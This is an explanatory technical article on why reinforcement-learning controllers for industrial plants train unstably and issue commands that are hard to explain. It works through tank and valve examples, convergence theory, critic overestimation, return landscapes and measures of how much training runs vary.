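# Unstable training and unexplained commands in reinforcement-learning controllers for physical plants

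## How a reinforcement-learning controller is trained and what goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves a decision rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Control engineers have tried it on industrial equipment such as distillation columns, paper machines, heating networks and valves. They call the equipment the *plant* and the learned rule, which turns measurements into commands, the *policy*. Most of this work has stayed in simulation, and the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes trials on physical systems as sparse.

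Training may swing, collapse or never settle, and a trained policy may send valves and motors commands that neither its developers nor the plant's operators can explain. Both problems recur. Siraskar (2020) encountered them in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* and shows examples under the captions "Inexplicable learning curves" and "Inexplicable controller actions". The work took 163 experiments, some of which ran for 20,000 episodes (practice runs) and more than 20 hours.

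### One tank, one valve

A simple example is a tank with a small hole in its floor and a valve on the pipe that fills it. The controller must hold the water at a set point, a target level that operators can change. Outflow is proportional to the square root of the level, so holding the water at 8 cm takes twice as much inflow as holding it at 2 cm, and no single valve position works for every set point.

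Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control*, trained policies on a close relative of this system. They stacked one tank above another, controlled the level in the lower one, and used a pump voltage between 0 and 10 volts where the example has a valve. Their settings can be borrowed for the example. Every two seconds the controller receives its measurements (the water levels) along with the set point, and the policy turns these into an actuator command, here the valve opening. A reward follows: minus the distance between level and set point, so that a level 3 cm off scores −3 and a perfect one scores 0. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted:

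G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps (200 seconds) away counted about 37% as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.9 it would have counted for almost nothing, and training would have done little to prevent an overshoot three minutes ahead.

The policy is a neural network with random initial weights, so at first the valve position is unrelated to the level. The training program also adds random noise to the commands, which is called exploration. Without it, the data would contain only the commands the current policy already produces.

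Many methods use two networks, an actor that chooses the command and a critic that estimates the return the command will bring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial for process engineers, describes the training cycle. At each step the program stores the measurement, command, reward and next measurement in a replay buffer, which held up to 50,000 records in the paper-machine example. It then draws a batch of 128 records at random, because consecutive records from a plant are too alike to make good training data. It moves the critic's estimate for each record towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and it moves the actor towards commands with higher estimates. The critic learns partly from its own estimates and the actor learns from the critic, so in theory training may never settle. Zhang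 and colleagues used a different method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has no replay buffer. It learns only from data that the current policy has just collected, and it limits how far one update may move the policy.

Training takes many samples. In simulation, plain PPO needed 20,000 to 25,000 to match a roughly tuned proportional controller, which sets the command in proportion to the error. At two seconds per sample, collecting that many on the real tank would take 11 to 14 hours, which is why training uses a simulator, a set of equations that stands in for the plant. The simulator for the double tank left out overflow, which can happen in the real tank. Engineers call the resulting difference in a policy's performance between the simulator and the plant the sim-to-real gap.

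Zhang and colleagues stress that an ordinary proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller handles this tank well, so it does not need reinforcement learning. A PID controller multiplies the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change each by a gain, then adds the results. The gains in Siraskar's valve study were 0.3631, 0.0045 and −1.72. When such a controller opens the valve to an odd position, an engineer can work out how much each term contributed. Model predictive control (MPC), the other industrial standard, forecasts the level with an explicit model and picks the commands that minimise a stated objective within stated limits. An engineer can read the model and the objective, and check which limit forced a command.

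The actor that Spielberg and colleagues trained has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, so there are 120,000 weights between those two layers alone, and none of them corresponds to anything an engineer could name. An automatic tuner also picked Siraskar's PID gains, but those gains belong to a simple, known formula, which the network lacks. A learned controller can still have advantages. On a constant set point, Siraskar's settled in about 220 seconds, compared with 700 for the PID, though with small ripples that the PID did not produce.

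### Four learning curves

A learning curve plots return against the amount of training. In a good run, the return starts low while the valve moves erratically, then climbs steadily and levels off near the best that the tank allows. Spielberg and colleagues got such a curve on their simulated paper machine, where the policy could follow basic set points in under 100 episodes and spent the remaining 400 learning to generalise.

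A learning curve may also level off far too low. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on the real double tank, the policy after 5,000 samples appeared to run the pump at maximum all the time, and after 15,000 it still failed the task. Because the tank was saturated, a little noise on the voltage hardly changed the level, so the new data held almost no information about how to improve the policy. Adding the rough proportional controller to the policy's output let training progress again. Training can also get stuck in simulation. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017), most exploration methods left a simulated running robot on its back, wriggling forwards.

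In wide oscillation, the return climbs and crashes between neighbouring points on the curve. This happens partly because each update is based on a small sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how an update that looks good on the sampled data can ruin performance, because the data come from the old policy and are a poor guide to a very different new one. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured the effect by giving copies of one policy a single update each, from different random batches, and running every copy. For a simulated two-legged walker trained with PPO, the returns after that update had a standard deviation of about 800. Replacing the critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns raised this to about 1,250. Also penalising states for which the new critic predicted frequent extreme returns cut it to about 200 at comparable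 average performance, so much of the spread was avoidable. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) also found good and bad policies very close together, although its networks learned by imitating examples rather than from rewards.

In late collapse, a policy performs well for a long time and then loses the skill as training continues. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports this for PPO in three of four simulated-robot tasks and three of six Atari video games. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the decline was gradual and did not occur in some robot tasks. These results don't show how often process controllers collapse in this way, but Siraskar saw networks saturate in several valve runs and attributed it to overtraining. A developer who keeps only the last policy of a long run may lose a better one from earlier in training.

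### What a flat curve leaves open

Even if the tank's curve rises and then stays level for a thousand episodes, the policy may be poor and training may not be finished.

A flat return curve doesn't show that the controller has learned, since a policy that never improves, such as one that keeps the pump at full voltage, also produces a flat curve. To tell whether the return is good, we need to compare it with a baseline, such as the return that a PID controller earns on the same reward. Jabs and colleagues note that even policies with the same return often behave very differently. For example, one policy might hold a valve at 40% while another switches it between 30% and 50% every two seconds. A large, slow tank averages out the flow, so the level barely differs and the two returns are nearly equal.

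An agent's preferred actions can keep changing after its scores have levelled off. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the action that a game-playing agent prefers. In a typical Atari set-up, it changed in about 10% of states, and still in about 5% late in training, when scores had stopped moving. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

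Those agents choose from a short list of buttons, and a tiny shift in two nearly equal estimates can change the choice. A valve command varies continuously, so the 5% does not apply to the tank, but the same reasoning does. Return constrains the policy only where a change in behaviour would reduce reward. Elsewhere, the policy can keep changing while the return curve stays flat.

### Four reasons for a command nobody can explain

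Now suppose that training is over, the tank is in service, and the valve does something odd.

The policy may be wrong, meaning that another command would have earned more of the reward used in training. The saturated pump is a clear case. Siraskar found another after replacing the simulated process behind the valve with one that responded differently. The controlled flow stuck near 35 and stayed there when the target was lowered. Comparing the policy with a conventional controller on the same reward will usually reveal this kind of fault. The remedy is more training with better exploration or a wider range of conditions, and the policy should not control the plant until that is done.

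A policy can also be right for a reward that omits something important. The tank's reward depends only on level error, so a flickering valve doesn't lower it. Siraskar's reward likewise covered tracking error and flow limits but not valve movement, and the study concluded that the PID would wear the valve less. The ripples came mainly from the time delay in the process, but the reward gave the policy no incentive to remove them. More training on the same reward won't help and may make the problem worse. Someone responsible for the plant has to decide how much level error to accept in exchange for less valve wear, and a developer then has to write that tradeoff into the reward and retrain the policy.

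These two causes can be hard to tell apart. When Spielberg and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated heating and ventilation system, the air temperature stayed persistently off its set point, even though the reward penalised that error. Longer episodes did not fix the problem. A cruder reward, which was 0 whenever the error had shrunk since the last step and −1 otherwise, mostly did. The policy was wrong by the original reward, yet changing the reward helped, apparently because the new one was easier to learn from.

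A command may also be right but unfamiliar. In the double tank, a good policy cuts the inflow while the lower level is still short of its target, because water already in the upper tank will make up the difference. This looks like a mistake to an operator who watches only the lower gauge. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a well-performing policy may lose operators' acceptance if its patterns differ from those of the rules they know. In such a case, operators need an explanation, and retraining the policy to match old habits would lose the improvement. But developers would also like to believe that a bad policy is right and only unfamiliar, so that claim needs separate evidence.

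Finally, the fault may lie outside the policy. *Approximate Dynamic Programming based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear systems* (2023) describes a laboratory three-tank rig in which a pressure sensor measures each level, a data-acquisition system passes the reading to a computer, and an interface board carries the command to the pump. Any of these components can fail. If the sensor sticks at 2 cm, a sound policy will open the valve and keep it open. The sensor then needs repair, and retraining on its faulty readings would only fit the policy to them. Commands can also come from other parts of the control system. In the heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied at a research factory in Darmstadt, a fallback controller takes over when a storage temperature leaves its limits, and a separate rule keeps the combined heat and power units running for at least three hours. It makes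 sense to check for such causes first, because an engineer can identify them quickly by logging what the policy received, what it sent and what reached the equipment.

In real cases, these causes occur together. The Darmstadt policy kept switching a heat store between charging and discharging and never started the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the lack of forecasts in its inputs, the weights in the reward, and a discount factor that undervalued future rewards. With one command every three minutes, a day has 480 steps, so a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, would reduce a saving one day away to less than 1% of its value. They did not test the three causes separately, so their diagnosis is an informed judgement.

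### The assurance problem

Someone has to judge whether a controller is safe before it goes into service. For a learned controller, the assessor receives one saved policy, which is a file of weights. A different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) or a few more updates might have produced a different policy, and the assessor has no document giving the reason for any of the saved one's commands.

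Testing a saved policy is indispensable, but it does not make the training history irrelevant. Although the policy is a fixed function, tests cover only a finite set of conditions, and for the conditions in between an assessor normally relies on understanding the design. For a PID loop, the assessor can calculate stability from the known gains and a model of the plant. Siraskar attempted the same for the learned valve controller by fitting linear approximations to the controller and the plant. The resulting stability margins were comfortable, but they did not predict that the flow would stick at 35 once the process changed.

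The history also matters because developers choose which policy to submit. If they train many and keep the one that does best on a set of tests, its score on those tests will overstate its performance. Developers will also have to choose again when they retrain. Lademann and colleagues point out that industrial energy systems keep changing, through wear, new components or new tariffs, which may require retraining, usually with a fresh search for training settings. Each retraining yields a new policy, and test results for the old one do not automatically apply to it. The controller that Spielberg and colleagues propose keeps learning in service. When they doubled the simulated paper machine's response to steam, the controller found a new policy in about 400 seconds. Such adaptation is useful to the plant, but it means the assessor's evidence is about a policy that is no longer in use.

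A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, therefore has to cover both the file and the procedure that produced it.

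## Why theory allows learning that never settles and commands that look wrong

Some theorems guarantee that training ends at the right policy, but they cover simpler methods than the ones that produce neural-network controllers. Outside their scope, training can diverge even on a problem with two states. Theory also explains some odd commands. The command that earns the most reward can be an extreme one, and a policy with a high return can still be unstable on some plants.

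### What the convergence theorems cover

Q-learning estimates the return that each command will bring in each state. In its tabular form, every pair of state and command has its own cell in a table. After each step, the program moves one cell part of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state:

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u)]

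Here s is the state, u is the command, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the commands u′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far the cell moves. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) recounts that Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that this process converges. The table ends up with the true return of every command under the best policy if training keeps visiting every cell and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

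For a plant, the table soon becomes too large. On the double tank, 100 readings for each level, 100 set points and 100 pump voltages would make 100 million cells. Developers therefore use function approximation, in which one formula with adjustable weights supplies the estimates for all states. The simplest formula is linear, a weighted sum of features of the state. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that, with a linear formula, temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state under a given policy, converges with probability one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the most important condition here, which is that the data must be on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy being evaluated. The theorem also covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy.

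Deep actor-critic training breaks most of these assumptions. The critic is a nonlinear network, and the policy it evaluates changes while it learns. A replay buffer supplies data from older policies, which makes the training off-policy. Developers often keep the step size constant. The theorems also require the program to receive the whole state, but a plant's sensors may not measure all of it.

PPO discards old data and so avoids the problem with the replay buffer, but its critic is still a nonlinear network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, cites an example where on-policy learning also diverges. Training may still succeed, but no theorem rules out failure.

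### Two states and one shared weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also devised an example of divergence that is small enough to work through by hand. Two states share one weight, w. The estimated value of state A is w, and that of state B is 2w. State A always leads to state B. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero, and w = 0 gives both exactly.

Suppose that w starts at 10, with a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and that training uses only the transition from A to B. The target for A is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, well above the current estimate of 10, so the update raises w to 10.98. But this also raises the estimate for B, to 21.96. The gap between A's estimate and its target was 9.8 and is now about 10.8, so the correction has made the error larger. In general:

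w ← w + α(0 + γ · 2w − w) = w[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With these numbers, every update multiplies w by 1.098, and 100 updates multiply it by about 11,500. The estimate for a state whose true value is zero then exceeds 100,000. A smaller step size only delays this growth, which takes about 9,500 updates at α = 0.001. The weight grows whenever the discount factor is above 0.5, and controllers for slow plants need factors far above that.

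Data from state B would stop the growth. Suppose B ends the run with no further reward. The correct value of B is then zero, so the estimate 2w is too high by 2w, and an update there multiplies w by 1 − 4α, or 0.6. Under on-policy training the two transitions occur equally often, so each pair of updates multiplies w by about 0.66 and w shrinks to zero. If training makes six or more updates at A for every one at B, w grows again. A replay buffer can hold such an uneven mix because its records come from policies that visited the states in other proportions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a similar example in which one of two states gets 99% of the weight. The correct answer is still an equilibrium in that example, but a repelling one, so even a tiny error grows.

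Researchers use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation, off-policy data, and bootstrapping, which means learning from one's own estimates. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the underlying problem is that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective. Each update moves the target along with the estimate, so training need not steadily reduce any quantity. The controller that Spielberg and colleagues trained for the paper machine has all three elements.

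Still, the triad is a poor predictor of failure. Deep Q-learning combines all three elements, yet it learned to play many Atari games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out. Some off-policy methods, including some for actor-critic control, have convergence proofs, according to *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024). But such proofs typically assume linear features, so they don't carry over to a network with several hundred units per layer. The two-state example proves that divergence is possible, but experiments are needed to show how often it happens in practice.

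### Critics that estimate too high

A critic's estimates can also stay finite and still be badly wrong. For example, ten valve openings might each have a true value of zero, while the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A program that takes the highest of the ten estimates will get 1.54 on average, because it tends to select the opening that the critic overestimates most.

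Actor-critic methods do not take an explicit maximum over a list, but Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that they have the same bias. The proof compares two small updates from the same policy, one that follows the critic's estimates and one that follows the true values, which a real program does not know. The first update produces a policy whose estimated value is at least as high as the second policy's, but whose true value is no higher. So if the critic's estimate for the second policy is not too low on average, its estimate for the first, which the actor adopts, will be too high.

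This bias enters at every update and feeds into later targets. Fujimoto and colleagues write δ for the error that each update leaves behind, and show that the critic ends up estimating the discounted sum of r − δ instead of the discounted sum of r, so small errors of the same sign add up over the horizon. If the ten valve openings recur at every step with fresh errors, the estimate settles where Q = γ(Q + 1.54). For a tank where every true value is zero, that gives an estimate of about 14 at γ = 0.9 and about 152 at γ = 0.99. A slow plant requires a long horizon, which makes the problem worse.

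The critic's overestimates do harm mainly when they are larger for some commands than for others, because the actor only compares commands with one another. If the critic overrates one poor command more than the rest, the actor moves towards it. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can follow, in which a poor critic rates poor commands highly and so reinforces them. To test whether the critic overestimates in practice, they trained DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method, on two simulated walking robots for a million steps. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the returns the policy went on to earn over 1,000 episodes.

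A standard remedy is to choose the action with one critic and estimate its value with another. If the two critics' errors are independent, which they rarely are, the expected error in the ten-openings example falls from 1.54 to zero. Fujimoto and colleagues first used a slowly updated copy of the same critic to estimate the value, but it was too similar to the original to help much. Two separately trained critics did better, but some bias remained because both learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates.

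Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, clipped double Q-learning, uses the smaller of the two critics' estimates as the target. In the example, the expected error is then about −0.05, or about −0.56 if the choice of opening does not depend on either critic's errors. So the method can replace an overestimate with an underestimate, as *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) also notes. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable, because the actor avoids commands that the critic underrates, and the error does not spread. But *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats underestimation as a fault that needs its own correction. On a plant, underestimation is likely to produce a policy that passes over good commands.

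Errors in the critic can also produce odd commands directly. If the critic has a narrow, spurious peak at a valve opening of 73%, the actor will move there, although nothing about the tank favours that opening. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this tendency of deterministic policies to overfit to peaks in the value estimate. TD3, the algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues propose, counters it by adding noise to the commands used to compute the critic's targets, which pushes the value estimates of neighbouring commands closer together.

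### A small change in gain

Even if the critic were perfect, a small change of policy could ruin performance. Take a plant with one state x, the distance from the set point, and a command u that changes it directly:

x′ = x + u, with u = −kx, so x′ = (1 − k)x

The only thing to learn is the gain k, and the cost is the sum of x² over 100 steps, starting from x = 1.

| Gain k | Factor on x at each step | Cost over 100 steps |
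|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 5.3 |
| 1.99 | −0.99 | 44 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 100 |
| 2.01 | −1.01 | 314 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | about 900 million |

The error shrinks at every step when k is below 2 and grows when k is above 2. The cost is a smooth function of k, but it rises by a factor of about 170 million between k = 1.9 and k = 2.1.

Accurate training would not go over this cliff, because at k = 1.9 the cost falls as the gain moves back towards its best value of 1. Training would cross it only because of an unlucky batch of data, an error in the critic, or a reward that favours high gain for some other reason.

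The plant can also change while the policy stays the same. If the actuator is 10.5% stronger than in the simulator, a gain of 1.9 on the plant has the same effect as a gain of 2.1 in the simulator, so a policy that looked acceptable in simulation would be unstable on the plant.

Real actuators have limits, so the error would not grow to millions. If the command must stay between −1 and 1 and k = 2.1, a small initial error grows until x alternates between about −0.5 and 0.5. The command then jumps from one limit to the other at every step. An operator would see a chattering valve, caused by an excessive gain.

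### Rough return landscapes

A neural-network policy has thousands of weights instead of one gain. The map from those weights to the return is the *return landscape*. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) examined how rough it is. The researchers took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, saved at various stages of training by PPO, TD3 and a third common algorithm. From each policy they made 1,000 independent single updates, then ran each updated policy without exploration noise. The simulator was also deterministic, so any spread in the returns from one starting policy came from the single update.

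Policies with the same average return differed widely in this spread. For many, some updates cut the return to less than half of its most common value, and in the worst cases roughly 10% of updates did so. The failures were sudden. When Rahn and colleagues ran a successful and a failing copy of the same walking policy side by side, the two earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep and fell. The update had moved a policy that was already close to falling slightly closer, without making it worse everywhere.

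Rahn and colleagues also found that stable and unstable policies can lie on the same path. Averaging the weights of two policies from the same run, in any proportion, almost never caused the return to collapse, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. Collapses were common when the two policies came from different runs. The researchers used this finding to stabilise policies. Before accepting an update, their program simulates a batch of possible next updates and rejects the change if the worst returns get worse. Forty updates with this filter reduced the share of failures more than 40 ordinary updates did. The method requires many simulated runs for every update, so it is practical in a fast simulator but not on a real tank. They also conclude that developers should not deploy the last policy of a run by default.

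In reply, Jabs and colleagues proposed a less demanding remedy for the spread. They suspected that the spread arises because updates become erratic when the critic's estimates vary little while the actual returns vary a lot. On four simulated robots, they measured the correlation between the critic's values and the returns after an update. It was 0.20 for the two-legged walker, about 0.5 for two others and 0.74 for a running robot called HalfCheetah. Their remedy, a penalty on extreme predicted returns, narrowed the spread in the three tasks with weaker correlation. In HalfCheetah it widened the spread from a standard deviation of 265 to 413, and rejecting bad updates also widened it, to 370. These results fit their hypothesis, but four tasks are too few to establish it, and Jabs and colleagues leave a formal theory to future work. A developer can't assume that either remedy will help on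 a new plant.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, trace roughness in the return to the plant itself. If two runs start a tiny distance apart and the gap grows by a factor of e^λ per step, the effect on future cost grows at the same rate, while discounting multiplies it by γ per step. When λ is larger than −log γ, the effect grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and the return can become so jagged that it has no slope for training to follow. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is growth of about 1% per step.

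They illustrate this with a plant whose next state is θ times its present state, limited to between −1 and 1, with a cost equal to the state's distance from zero. At θ = 1.1, a run that starts exactly at zero has zero cost. A run that starts one millionth away reaches the limit after about 145 steps and has a cost of about 26, out of a possible 100.

The theorem applies to infinitely long runs. If the run is finite and the dynamics are smooth, the return is also smooth, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but it may be extremely steep, as in the gain example. Training programs also introduce real jumps in the return when they end a run early after a failure, as *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes.

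The learning method also matters. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) found that optimisation on a small grid was difficult even with exact gradients, and that more random policies smoothed the optimisation landscape in larger tasks. That smoothness may be lost in deployment, where a controller normally runs without the added randomness. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared PPO with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing many randomly altered copies of it. On simple control and grid tasks, the evolved policies' weights could move 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as PPO's, depending on the measure, before the policy stopped solving the task. The comparison includes only policies that had solved their task, which excluded 27% of PPO's policies in the last five tasks.

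Most of this evidence comes from robots that can fall over. A tank drains faster when it is fuller, so under a constant valve opening small differences in level tend to shrink, and the tank's landscape should be gentler. Plants with unstable operating points, such as a reactor whose own heat speeds up the reaction, are more like the walking robots. High gains and delays can destabilize either kind of plant.

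### Why the best command may be an extreme one

A policy may also use the extreme positions of a valve because the reward makes them optimal. The derivation comes from optimal control, and Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, apply it to reinforcement learning. It assumes that the command enters the dynamics linearly and has limits:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

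The function f describes how the plant changes on its own, and g describes how strongly the command acts on it. A tank fits this form if u stands for the inflow, rescaled so that −1 means a closed valve and 1 a fully open one. The outflow is not linear in the level, but f doesn't have to be linear. The controller has to maximise the total of r(s) − c(u) over time, where c is a penalty for effort.

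According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best command at every moment maximises a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(u) + p[f(s) + g(s)u]

The factor p is the rate at which the remaining total rises with the state. Only two terms contain the command u, so the controller has to maximise qu − c(u), where q = p·g(s) is the value of each extra unit of command.

With no penalty on effort, this is qu, a straight line. Its maximum is at one end of the permitted range, so the best command is 1 when q is positive and −1 when q is negative, whatever the size of q. The best command therefore opens the valve fully whether the tank is slightly below its set point or almost empty. This is bang-bang control, and Seyde and colleagues also observed it in policies they trained on simulated robots.

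With a quadratic penalty, c(u) = u², the controller maximises qu − u², which peaks at u = q/2, where the slope q − 2u is zero. The command varies in proportion to q until it reaches its limits at q = −2 and q = 2. Multiplying the penalty by a weight ρ changes the best command to q/(2ρ), so a larger weight gives gentler commands. An absolute-value penalty, c(u) = |u|, does not stop the valve from jumping, because the best command is zero while q lies between −1 and 1 and extreme outside that range.

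When q is zero and there is no charge, every command gives the same H, so the principle does not determine u. This happens when a tank is at its set point, where a little more water is worth nothing. The best policy opens the valve fully until the water reaches the set point, then holds the partial opening that makes inflow match outflow. A controller that uses only the extremes has to switch between them to hold the level, possibly infinitely often in continuous time. Theory therefore justifies a fully open valve during filling, but not chattering at the set point. The chattering persists because it barely reduces the reward.

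The result is weaker for actual controllers because they work in discrete steps. In the plant x′ = x + u, with u limited to between −1 and 1, the best commands from x = 4.5 are −1 four times and then −0.5, which brings x exactly to the target. If the cost is x² + 2u² and the run is long, the best gain near the target falls from 1 to 0.5, which spreads the correction over several steps.

Holding the level in a real tank takes a steady inflow. If the reward penalized the valve opening itself, the policy would let the level sit below its set point to reduce the penalty. Penalizing changes in the command avoids this.

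### High returns from unstable policies

A long enough test on a single plant exposes instability, because the cost keeps growing. But developers often train a policy on many versions of a plant, to prepare it for uncertainty about the real one, and each training run is short. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022) argue in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* that under these conditions a policy can be unstable on some versions even if it is locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves its average return.

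In their argument, each version of the plant has its own stability limit on how sharply the command can respond to the measurements, set only by that version's physics. For the simple plant with a sampling interval Δt, the gain must lie between 0 and 2/Δt, which gives the limit of 2 in the table above. The return, however, is an average over all versions, weighted by how often each occurs, so a response that is unstable on a rare version can still raise the return if it improves performance enough on the common ones.

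For example, suppose that one in 10,000 of the simple plants has an actuator 2.2 times as strong as the others, and that training runs last ten steps from x = 1. The ordinary plants do best at k = 1, while the strong one is unstable above k = 0.91. The average cost is lowest, about 1.005, at k = 0.96, where the error on the strong plant grows by 11% at every step. The best gain that keeps both kinds of plant stable has an average cost of about 1.009, so minimizing the average cost rules it out. With runs of 100 steps, the cost on the strong plant would be large enough to move the best gain back to a stable value.

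Song and colleagues tested the idea with PPO on a simulated robot that has to press a peg against a surface of unknown stiffness. As precautions, they used a reward that penalised changes in the command and training runs of eight seconds, about four times as long as the task needs. Every thousand episodes, they tested the policy on 8,000 random cases of 16 seconds each. The learning curve was stable, but a few cases ended in oscillation or drifted away from the target. The share with a large final error rose as training continued but stayed below 0.5%. With a stricter threshold, it rose from 0.06% after 5,000 episodes to 0.85% after 9,000. A simple proportional controller within the stable range does the same task without oscillating or drifting.

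Drift can occur because the return does not include what happens after a training run ends. A network can hold the plant near the target for the whole run even if the plant would eventually settle somewhere else. Song and colleagues therefore gave the network the accumulated error as an input, much like the integral term of a PID controller. This improved the return from about −1,000 to −100. Some cases of oscillation and drift remained, and they disappeared from the test only when the training also enforced a stability limit on the network's response, calculated from a model of the robot.

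The experiment shows that a policy with a good, steady return can be unstable in rare cases, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. It doesn't prove that the policy was a local optimum, since PPO may not have finished improving it. The constrained version also had a better return, about −70 compared with −100, so high reward did not require instability in this task. Song and colleagues leave open how often the effect occurs in applications. An assessor could still easily miss it, because if one case in 200 is unstable, a test of 100 random cases has about a 60% chance of finding none.

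### The same reading, a different command

Some commands look arbitrary although the policy is stable and close to optimal. One cause is delay. Suppose that each command in the simple plant takes effect one step late. The highest stable gain then falls from 2 to 1, which is why a policy trained without the delay may oscillate on the real plant. The best policy also changes, because it has to allow for the command already on its way:

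u = −(x + previous command)

If x is 1 and the previous command was 0, the controller sends −1. At the next step x is still 1, because that command has not yet taken effect, and the controller sends 0. An operator sees the same error twice but two different responses, the second of which is to do nothing.

If the policy does not receive its previous command as an input, it cannot distinguish these two situations, so it sends the same command in both. Hidden state causes the same problem. In the double tank, a low reading in the lower tank calls for a high inflow if the upper tank is empty and a low one if it is full. Suppose the right pump settings are 80% and 20%, the two cases are equally common, and the penalty is the squared distance from the right setting. The best command based only on the lower level is then 50%, which is wrong in both cases. A network with memory can do better by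 inferring the upper level from past readings. Its command then depends on those readings, so an engineer who looks only at the current measurements will not find the reason for it.

When actuators are redundant, the reward does not explain their individual commands. If two identical valves feed one tank, for example, only their combined flow affects the level. Openings of 20% and 60% fill the tank as fast as 70% and 10% and earn the same reward. The split therefore depends on the random initial weights and on noise during training, and it can keep changing after the return has levelled off.

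A penalty on the sum of the squared openings would separate the two splits, because the sum is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 for one and 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.50 for the other. An even split of 40% each gives 0.32. A penalty on the total opening would not separate them, since both add up to 80%. With the squared term in the reward, there is one best split, and an engineer can explain why the policy should choose it.

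## How much repeated training runs differ, and what reduces the difference

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce a good controller and a useless one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The 2018 paper also showed that details such as the network design and the scale of the reward could change the results. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan et al., 2020) proposed separate measures for instability within a run and differences between runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) examined conclusions drawn from only a few runs and found that several well-known improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed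 after accounting for statistical uncertainty.

Many papers now report a confidence interval around the average score. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) objects that this interval shows only how precisely researchers know the average. The interval narrows as they add runs, even if the runs differ as much as before. Many studies still do not report the spread between runs on a single task. The average helps researchers compare algorithms, but a plant receives one policy, usually from one run, so its owner needs to know how bad a run can be.

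### Measures of reliability

Suppose that a developer trains the tank controller ten times and rates each finished policy from 0 to 100. Eight runs score 90 and two score 10. The common measures give very different pictures of these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of scores divided by number of runs | 74 |
| Standard error | Standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs | 11 |
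| Interquartile mean | Mean after dropping the lowest and highest quarters | 90 |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the mean | 34 |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by the size of the mean | 0.46 |
| 5th to 95th percentile range | Distance between a near-worst and a near-best run | 80 |
| Worst-run average | Mean of the worst 20% of runs | 10 |

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean because a few unusual runs cannot distort it. Here it leaves out both failed runs, which is a serious drawback for a plant owner. The standard error is also a poor warning of failure, because with 100 runs in the same proportions it would drop from 11 to about 3, even though a fifth of the runs would still fail.

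The standard deviation can mislead too. One standard deviation either side of the mean covers scores from 40 to 108, which leaves out the two failures and includes scores that no run can reach. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in a simulated pendulum task, where 30% of PPO runs failed and their scores fell outside the range. They also trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy method that encourages randomness in the policy. Across both methods and 59 tasks, only about 32% of the sets of results were compatible with a bell curve. They therefore prefer to report the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range of scores.

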